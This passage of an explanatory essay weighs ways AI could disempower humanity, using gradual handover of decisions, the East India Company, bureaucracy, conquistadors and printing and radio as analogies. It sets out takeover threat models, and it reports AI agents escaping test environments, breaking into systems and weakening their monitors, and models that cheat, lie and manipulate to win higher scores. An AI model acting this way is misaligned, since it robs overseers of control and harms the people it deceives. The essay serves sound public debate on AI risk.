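People could also lose influence over decisions without anyone taking it from them. Suppose a supermarket chain lets AI decide how much stock to order, because the AI wastes less food than the buyers did. A year later the AI also sets prices, then picks suppliers, and eventually chooses where to open shops. The managers have a good reason for every step, but after ten years nobody at the company may understand the business well enough to overrule the AI. If most companies and government departments did the same, people might no longer be able to steer the economy or the state.

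Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives a similar example in *The Silent Consensus*, a personal essay on the company's website. In his example, AI runs nearly every part of a business, and does it better than rivals whose staff use AI as an aid. If people only slow the business down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to stop interfering.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so handing over decisions isn't enough by itself. People have handed great power to large organisations before and regained some of it, and how they did so may help show whether they could do the same with AI.

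### What keeps PepsiCo in check

Christiano imagined PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cared about. He thought this would be surprising today, because people staff the company and those people have to obey the law.

Employees and the law both constrain a company like PepsiCo, and both constraints weaken if machines manage it. Employees who dislike what the company is doing can argue, leak documents or quit. If machines replace them, nobody is left to do this. The law still applies, but judges and regulators have to understand what the company did and why, which gets harder as its decisions get faster and more complex.

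One answer is to keep human managers and give them AI assistants. Christiano doubted that this could last, because the amount of work to supervise would grow so much. He imagined some of the world's 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion office workers. Even if everyone became a manager, each would supervise a thousand workers. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about two and a half minutes per worker, or 14 seconds if there are 70 trillion workers. The machines that people left alone would then outnumber and outperform the ones they supervised closely.

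Christiano hoped people could still prevent this, partly because he thought rules to keep machines from pursuing their own goals would sacrifice much less human welfare than rules to stop faster growth or falling wages.

### The trading company that governed India

A company can escape control without the help of machines. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For about 150 years it mostly traded from coastal settlements. It hired soldiers to guard the settlements and later sent them to war against Indian rulers and French rivals. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, so a company owned by shareholders came to govern about 20 million people or more.

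The East India Company's directors in London had not planned an empire, and they often told their staff to avoid expensive wars. But a letter took about six months to reach India, and officers there could make a fortune from conquest. When famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, the Company went on collecting taxes while millions died. The British government had a reason to tolerate this, since the Company paid it £400,000 a year from 1767.

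Parliament was able to intervene when the East India Company ran short of money in 1772. It lent the Company £1.4 million and in return appointed a governor-general and a council to run Bengal. In 1784 a second law put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers and condemned wars of conquest. Even so, Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large parts of India before London replaced him. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether from 1833. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's own Indian soldiers.

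Parliament could regain control of the East India Company because the Company still needed loans, troops and a charter from Britain, and the charter came up for renewal every twenty years. The Company's officers were also British subjects whom Parliament could recall or put on trial. It tried the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, but acquitted him. Even with these advantages, Parliament took 85 years to regain control.

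The people of India did not regain control in 1858. They had no vote in Parliament, and India became independent only in 1947. The case weakens one part of Christiano's argument, because the East India Company consisted entirely of people, who served its shareholders and themselves at the expense of the people they ruled. Having human staff made the Company easier to control from London, but did not make it serve human interests in general.

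### Officials whom rulers couldn't replace

Civil servants gained influence more quietly. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in the early 20th century. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise his model as a disciplined, rule-bound hierarchy of professionals the state chooses on merit. In an extract in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber describes officials who train for years, keep written files, and are loyal to the purpose of their office rather than to a master.

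Each of these features was an improvement. American presidents used to hand out government jobs to party supporters. In 1881 a man who had failed to get such a job shot President Garfield, and two years later Congress made about a tenth of federal jobs depend on examinations. Later presidents extended the system to most federal jobs. The government became more competent, but a newly elected president could replace far fewer of its staff.

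Weber compared a ruler dealing with his officials to an amateur facing experts. His example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his decrees against serfdom. Weber also thought no ruler could dismiss all the officials, because a modern country can't function without them. In November 1918, when revolution toppled the German emperor, the new chancellor, Friedrich Ebert, appealed to the emperor's officials to stay at their posts.

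Weber's remedy was to let parliamentary committees question officials and see their files, and the German constitution of 1919 gave parliament that power. The United States went further with a 1946 law that required federal agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider the public's comments, and let courts overturn agency decisions. In 1974 Congress created its own budget office so it no longer had to rely on the president's figures.

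These remedies gave elected politicians some control, though they still complain about officials. The remedies worked because outsiders could learn what the officials knew. A committee could hire its own economists, and a judge could follow the reasoning in a file. With AI, the independent expert might have to be another AI. A company could switch AI suppliers much more easily than a government could replace its civil service. But if nobody at the company can do the work any more, its managers can't judge whether the new system is better.

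### A society that needs people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from single organisations to whole societies. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today. People influence all three on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because none of the three can function without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

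| | How it depends on people now | How AI could weaken this | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | In the United States, about 60% of output pays for labour, and consumers buy about 70% | Firms replace workers, who then have less to spend, and AI makes more of the investment decisions | Output grows, but AI systems use most of it and bid up the price of land and energy |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people, so ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to die out | AI creates and selects much of what people read and watch | Ideologies that harm people spread without needing human followers |
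| State | Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, as the previous section described | AI earns the revenue, does the work, and drafts and interprets the law | People still vote, but can't understand or challenge the laws |

Kulveit and colleagues give an example from culture, the least familiar part of the argument. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so the text became part of the data companies used to train later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

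In the milder outcome they describe, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, people can no longer afford necessities. Neither outcome requires AI to seek power or disobey anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. If the state also protected people from manipulative AI by deciding what they may see, it would gain power over their beliefs. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their earnings on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades to delay regulation.

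This argument explains how a loss of influence in one area could spread to the others, but doesn't show how likely that is. It relies most on the claim that firms which keep close human oversight will lose to firms that don't.

### Does competition punish oversight?

Competition can also favour human oversight. Suppose a person needs five minutes to check an AI's decision, at a cost of $5, and always spots a mistake. If the AI makes one mistake in every thousand decisions, checking pays whenever a mistake would cost the firm more than $5,000. Mistakes in many business decisions would cost more than that, so a firm that checked those decisions would outcompete one that didn't. But if the AI improves to one mistake in 100,000, checking pays only when a mistake would cost more than $500,000. So as AI improves, checking makes commercial sense for fewer decisions.

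The history of automated trading also suggests that competition can punish poor oversight without returning decisions to people. In August 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a rival took the firm over within a year. The industry didn't go back to human traders, but mostly relied on better automatic limits.

The calculation includes only what a mistake costs the firm. If the law made firms pay for all the harm their AI did to others, they would check more. Even then, checking catches individual mistakes and may not reveal a slow change in the company's purpose.

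### Votes, property and AI representatives

People would keep their legal rights even as they gradually lost influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners. In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, it argues that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI. Owners would also have little reason to let an AI spend their company's money on its own goals.

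This is a serious reply, because Parliament and Congress used votes and property rights to regain control in the past. But people can keep their rights and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not have to lose their land for this to happen, and they mostly stayed rich, so their decline is a good precedent only for the milder outcome.

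AI might even give people more influence than they have now. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI systems which faithfully serve their users could represent them in public debates and lawmaking that the users have no time to follow. A tenant's AI could comment on every proposed housing rule, while the tenant now gets a vote every few years. Laws might then match people's interests more closely than with elections alone. Kulveit and colleagues also list such AI delegates among their remedies. But delegates raise the same problem that Weber saw with officials, because a tenant who doesn't follow housing policy can't easily tell whether the delegate is doing a good job.

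Another objection is that people would notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the protest, political conflict and changes of mind that are common in the history of technology. Jedlička expects major disruption to come from people's reactions to the prospect of powerful AI, perhaps before it arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

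There is already some evidence of resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But they may object because of their electricity bills, and still be happy for AI to make decisions for them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that countries which restrict AI would fall behind those that don't, so resistance might have to succeed in several powerful countries at once.

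### How people hand decisions to AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how individuals lose influence over decisions to AI. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, and used Claude itself to identify those that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values.

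Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in 0.076%, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner. Claude wrote the exact messages and gave advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Some users who had sent messages drafted by AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

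In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its AI to win approval could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over more decisions.

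The study provides little information about companies. Programming made up about 40% of the conversations and looked almost harmless, because choosing how to write software rarely involves a person's deepest values. Yet a supermarket chain or an AI developer would gradually hand over its business through thousands of such choices. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. This figure doesn't show how many of the important decisions people still made.

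### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies began to argue in public about handing over decisions to AI. In October Dean Ball of OpenAI told an audience at Harvard that much of the industry silently expects machines to replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it's good. In November Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

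Three days after Wang's post, the news site Axios linked this argument to Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside the company, who said some employees agreed that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also pointed to a February interview in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured leaving decisions to AI where people's lives and safety depend on them.

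Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy, and that the case against them applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks using AI for tasks is often desirable and will save many lives, but may need limits where it destroys jobs too quickly or where AI builds its own successors. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

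The distinction between doing tasks and governing answers the charge that Amodei wants AI to rule, but it doesn't settle the worry about gradual loss of influence. Ordering stock, setting prices and choosing suppliers are tasks, not government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose control because AI does enough of these tasks, even if nobody votes to put AI in charge.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The companies do compete for the same customers, and all of them sell AI that takes on longer and longer tasks. The blogger thezvi argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that every alternative he knows of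 is at least as bad, except not building it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the related objection that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI, a decision the companies have already made for everyone else.

Amodei made his clearest concession about AI research, writing that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one new model after another without meaningful human supervision. He did not specify how much supervision would be enough. In the documents for its stock market launch that month, Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude speeds up work on the next.

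## Could AI systems take control quickly, as small groups of conquerors did?

If companies hand decisions to AI one at a time, people have years to change their minds. They might have much less time if misaligned AI tried to seize control. Many people doubt such an attempt could succeed, because an AI system would start with no army, no territory and little money.

A strong version of this doubt is that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. A would-be conqueror would have to start as something like China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An intelligence explosion inside one company might allow such growth, but progress in AI could also spread across many companies and countries.

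Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had heard this claim from people he respected, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. He answered it in a 2020 article published by AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, using the examples of three early 16th-century commanders who defeated much larger societies.

### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily in the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him. The next year Cortés had to leave the city to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, sent to arrest him for his illegal expedition. Soon after he returned, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. He regrouped in Tlaxcala, a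 state hostile to the Aztecs, and came back with a huge allied army and a small fleet for the lake around the city.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him. Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor's attendants, captured him and gave orders to his people through him. They later killed him and ruled through puppets. One puppet, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital.

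Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal by capturing the ocean's main ports. He often faced larger forces, and some had more cannons than he did. He failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo's claim that he had completed the plan by 1513 is too generous.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
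| Opponent | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Port cities and fleets around the Indian Ocean |
| Time taken | 1519 to 1521 | Capital taken in 1533, last Inca stronghold in 1572 | Main ports taken between 1510 and 1515 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some Inca generals, and peoples the Incas had conquered | Local rulers and soldiers |
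| Epidemic | Smallpox, from 1520 | Before he arrived | None |

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary but not sufficient for the conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts the warriors would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades.

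He later tested these ideas by writing down predictions before reading a 1,400-page history of both Spanish conquests. *predictions questions about conquistadors* reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. He was surprised, however, to learn that the Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he landed, so they did not lose for lack of news.

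Japan offers a rough comparison. The Dutch had warned its government before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country open to trade. Japan's rulers kept their distance from the visitors, and the country modernised without being conquered. Kokotajlo admits that Japanese unity or more modest American aims may explain this better.

Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as mostly a matter of convincing people to obey. A conqueror wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next. A force of 500 people that doubles after each win has more than 100,000 after eight wins, even though it started out weaker than everyone else combined.

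Kokotajlo infers that an AI could take control without miraculous weapons. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough. The war could be between two groups of people rather than between people and robots. A group with AI advisers could defeat the other, and by the end the advisers might be giving the orders.

### Who did the fighting?

Historians doubt that small groups of Spaniards conquered these empires. Restall calls the idea a myth in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking army in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Publishers Weekly summarizes his argument as being that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

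*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight books on the subject, goes further and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge armies. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often sought out the Spaniards for their own purposes. The Tlaxcalans, for example, wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and the Spaniards helped them do it.

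This makes the military achievement look smaller, but it does little to weaken Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on the conquerors having allies. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges, but their Spanish allies ended up ruling them. A government that used AI to defeat its rivals could make the same mistake. The history suggests an obvious defence, which is for rival groups of people to refuse such alliances, but a losing side would find that hard.

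Scholars also dispute how fast these conquests were. According to a review of *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books, the political scientist Jason Sharman holds that the Spanish took decades or even centuries to gain real control of the Americas after their first victories. For years they governed through local elites and existing systems of tribute. Kokotajlo replies that the turning point is when the losers lost their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences came much later. By that standard, Cortés probably needed only a few years.

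### Disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay that disease largely explains the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war, and Barnett cites an estimate that it killed 60 to 90% of the population within a few years. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had long lived with the same diseases, until the late 19th century. On this view, the lesson for AI is to worry about engineered pandemics.

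Kokotajlo answered that if a small force conquers a society 10,000 times its size after disease has killed nine-tenths of the people, it has still conquered one 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people loses more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its commanders die, its harvests fail, and it may stop functioning as a society. Kokotajlo thought the toll at the time was closer to half. He noted that the Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans, but as far as he knew, it didn't let small groups of outsiders take over their kingdoms.

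For a while he accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He changed his mind after reading three histories, partly because Cortés seemed to have ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the long history he read dates from the 19th century, and Dyck complains that many accounts of the conquest simply rework Cortés's own letters. Cortés had a strong reason to exaggerate his control in those letters, since he was writing to a king whose pardon he needed.

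Afonso is Kokotajlo's stronger example, because no epidemic or civil war helped him. Barnett answered that Afonso took trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo pointed out that Malacca was a city-state with a much larger army than Afonso's. Both are right, but the Portuguese were strongest at sea and mostly stayed near it. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* (2018) argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and by deferring to powerful states in Asia and Africa.

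### How big was the advantage?

Kokotajlo's conclusion about AI depends on the conquerors having only a modest advantage. A military historian quoted in the same discussion thinks the advantage was enormous. By his account, Native American weapons and tactics were thousands of years behind those of farming societies in Europe and Asia. Any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would probably have been enough, and a Roman legion could have done much the same if it could have got there. He also thinks no other ships in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships.

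Restall gives a more balanced explanation in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). He credits disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel swords, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Guns mattered little because damp powder often wouldn't fire. Kokotajlo adds that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

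If the military historian is right, the conquests show that a huge advantage can be enough, which nobody disputes. If Restall is right, a smaller advantage can be enough, but only against a society that is divided and in trouble. Both views contradict the claim that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined, since Cortés and Pizarro at first controlled almost none of the soldiers, food or money in the countries they invaded, but neither view supports the claim that a modest advantage is usually enough.

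### The conquerors who failed

Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Francisco de Montejo's early attempts to conquer Yucatán failed, and so did the first campaigns into the mountains of northern Oaxaca. Pedro de Alvarado had as much experience as anyone, having fought beside Cortés and led the invasion of Guatemala. But his 1534 expedition to the northern Inca lands lost many of its people in the snow of the Andes and found that another Spaniard had got there first.

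Portugal had similar failures. A Chinese fleet defeated its ships near Canton in 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell. Portugal also put huge numbers of men and large sums into wars in North Africa, and lost its king and most of his army in Morocco in 1578.

Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he picked only successes. He says that most of the failed parties in the Americas found no empire and starved, and that the Spaniards took both of the great empires there. He had also guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar case elsewhere, and found Afonso within about 20 minutes. That search is a reasonable test of whether there were other successes, but it would miss the failures, so it can't show how often such attempts work.

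AI systems could make far more attempts to take control than the conquistadors did, because companies run many copies of each model and keep building new ones. One success might be enough. But news of a failed attempt would reach every government within hours, whereas the Incas never heard about the Aztecs' defeat. People could then improve their defences, if the attempt was obvious enough for them to agree on what had happened.

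### Gorillas, dogs and people

Some people think AI and humanity will differ more than any two human societies have, so they compare species instead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the example of gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He argues that if machines became much more intelligent than people, our fate could depend on the machines in the same way (summarised in Oxford Martin School, 2014).

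The gorilla comparison shows that greater intelligence can give one species control over another's future without any hatred or plan to harm it. People reduced gorilla numbers mostly by hunting them for meat and clearing forests for farms. The weaker species can also do well if the stronger one wants it to. Mountain gorillas, for example, have recovered to more than a thousand because people decided to protect them.

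Gorillas didn't design people, but people do design AI systems. Bostrom counts this as our one advantage, because we get to make the first move. Developers choose what to train an AI on, test the result, and can decide not to release it. A closer comparison might therefore be animal breeding, in which people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones they could live with.

Critics argue that writers on AI risk choose animal comparisons that suit their conclusions. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which is charming when young but may maul its owner as an adult, could have chosen a golden retriever instead. Critics object similarly to a common argument from evolution, which holds that training might produce AI that doesn't want what its developers selected it for, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and people invented contraception. They reply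 that training may be more like a child's upbringing, and most children learn to behave fairly well.

Defenders reply that the critics rely on comparisons too. Critics who picture AI systems growing up inside our society and learning its values are comparing them to children. Defenders also say that a comparison can be useful for one point without fitting in general. People who compare AI to aliens at least admit that they don't know what it will want. Comparing future AI to today's chatbots may be more misleading, because it encourages people to assume that current methods will keep working.

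The chimpanzee and golden retriever analogies each show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The likelihood depends on what training selects for. A breeder who judged dogs only by how tidy the house looked each evening would keep both the dogs that learned not to chew the cushions and the dogs that learned to hide the chewed ones.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano thinks AI training has this problem. Since listing ways AI could change society in 2014, he has helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat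 more cleverly. A capable enough model might come to treat people as an obstacle to its score.

In that lecture, given in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said even the American president would have as little chance of stopping them as one person has of stopping the US Army. He put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could. He expects them to go more slowly, which would make the chance much lower, but he still thinks the risk would be exceptionally high.

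Christiano says that any such number is a subjective opinion and that he has no mathematical model behind it. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He may have become more worried since then, or he may consider 15% a high risk. He has become more confident that AI will speed up its own development, raising his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, partly because of how much mathematics AI did in October.

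Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, called a 10% figure from Hinton "not grounded on science". The same is true of any precise figure, including a very low one, because there are no past AI takeovers to count.

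Christiano's forecast depends less on the conquistador analogy than one might expect, because it doesn't need a small force to beat a large one. He was one of the people Kokotajlo was arguing against in 2020. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that within four years there could be billions of AI systems, better than the best people at everything and much faster. He calls them a second species that would outnumber and outsmart us. AI might then have more power than everyone else combined, and people would be the smaller side. The forecast depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own development that much, and on whether so many systems would act together against people.

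During 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had escaped from test environments, broken into other organisations' systems or weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. In an October interview described in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano said these events had done very small-scale harm, but the same behaviour in much more powerful systems could do irreversible harm. In his November lectures, he said the best-known case had followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. However, the agents had not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

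## Will AI change what people believe, as printing and radio did?

An AI system that tried to take control would probably have to persuade some people to help it, but AI could also change what people believe without any such plan, as printing and radio did. Printing made text cheap, so many more people could publish and read. Radio let whoever ran the stations speak to millions of people at once. AI resembles both, because it writes text at almost no cost and a few companies run the systems that most people use. Unlike a press or radio station, it can also talk with each person and answer their objections.

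Easily produced text could spread falsehoods faster than anyone can correct them. Control over distribution could let a few people shape public opinion. Arguments tailored to each person could persuade people whom a pamphlet or speech would not.

### What printing changed

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened shops in about 200 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds, according to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Over the next century, cities with an early press grew 60% faster than otherwise similar cities.

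Cities that got early presses had grown no faster than others before 1500, which suggests that printers had not just chosen promising places. Printing also spread outwards from Mainz, so cities closer to it were more likely to get an early press. Because distance from Mainz had no link to earlier growth, Dittmar used only the differences in adoption explained by distance, and still found that printing had a large effect on city growth. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants learned from printed manuals how to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. The estimate therefore shows that printing changed what people could do for a living, but it is weaker evidence about what they believed.

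In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known argument that printing changed what people believed. She counted printing among the causes of the Protestant Reformation and modern science, according to Williams's *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (2004). Scribes made few copies of a book, and the accuracy of each depended on the scribe's skill. Printing let an author send the same reliable text to scholars in many cities.

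Critics reply that people, not presses, made books reliable. The historian Johns (2006) explains that early printed copies varied a great deal, and that printers and readers had to work to make texts uniform. Johns still agrees with Eisenstein that the arrival of print was one of the most important episodes in Western history. If Johns is right, whether AI makes knowledge more or less reliable will depend on how people build and check it.

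Printing was critical to the spread of the Reformation, which began in Wittenberg in 1517 with Martin Luther's attack on the Church. When people in Strasbourg, 500 kilometres away, wanted a pamphlet from Wittenberg, a local printer usually reprinted it instead of ordering copies, so the message could spread without anybody organising it. In Germany, cities with early presses grew more slowly than others between 1500 and 1800. Dittmar thinks the religious wars that followed the Reformation may have cancelled out some of printing's economic gains.

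Printing also helped spread witch-hunting. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but courts had rarely tried them in large numbers. In the 15th century, some theologians developed a new theory that witches belonged to a conspiracy led by the devil. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, whose own prosecutions had met with opposition, published the theory in *Malleus Maleficarum*, along with advice for judges on how to question and convict witches. Printers produced 14 editions by 1520. Between 1450 and 1750, European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

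The book can't have been the only cause. In records from 553 Central European cities, the odds that a city would start trials were about 30% higher after a decade with roughly three new editions than after a decade with one. But cities close to the printers were no more likely to start trials than distant ones, and the number of editions may have risen along with other causes of persecution. Trials in nearby cities also encouraged a city to hold its own. Printing probably spread the idea from a few theologians to many magistrates, who then copied one another.

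Many people feared that AI would do similar harm to elections by making it easy to produce deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, recordings or videos of things that never happened. In December 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem and technology isn't the solution either. Their conclusion is plausible, because a campaign that wants to mislead voters can already put a false caption on a real photograph. But a list of known deepfakes can't include any that fooled everyone, and AI has improved a lot since 2024. The 78 deepfakes are also little evidence about the effects of chatbots that argue with voters.

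### German radio before and after January 1933

Radio in Germany is a better test of what control over distribution can do, because control changed hands suddenly while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same. Until 1929 the stations mostly broadcast music, plays and lectures. That year the democratic government added political news that favoured its side, and gave the Nazis and Communists no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations.

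*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used the location and power of transmitters to work out which places could receive a signal. It then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without radio.

| Election | What radio broadcast | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | News that favoured the democratic government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
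| March 1933 | Five weeks of Nazi propaganda | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio therefore lowered the Nazi vote by about four points under one government and raised it by about three under the next. Neither effect decided the Nazis' rise. Their vote grew about sevenfold between 1928 and 1930, as the Depression began, even though radio broadcasts were hostile to them. Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among politicians, before his party had any airtime. His propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, exaggerated when he claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Still, the gain of 2.9 points came in only five weeks, even though the poor workers whom the campaign mainly targeted seldom owned a radio.

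Once the Nazis had full control, the effect of propaganda depended on what listeners already believed. Radio increased the number of antisemitic letters that readers sent to a Nazi newspaper and the number of Jews deported, mostly after ordinary Germans denounced them. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues identified partly by whether residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, propaganda reduced both letters and deportations.

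### A medium that answers back

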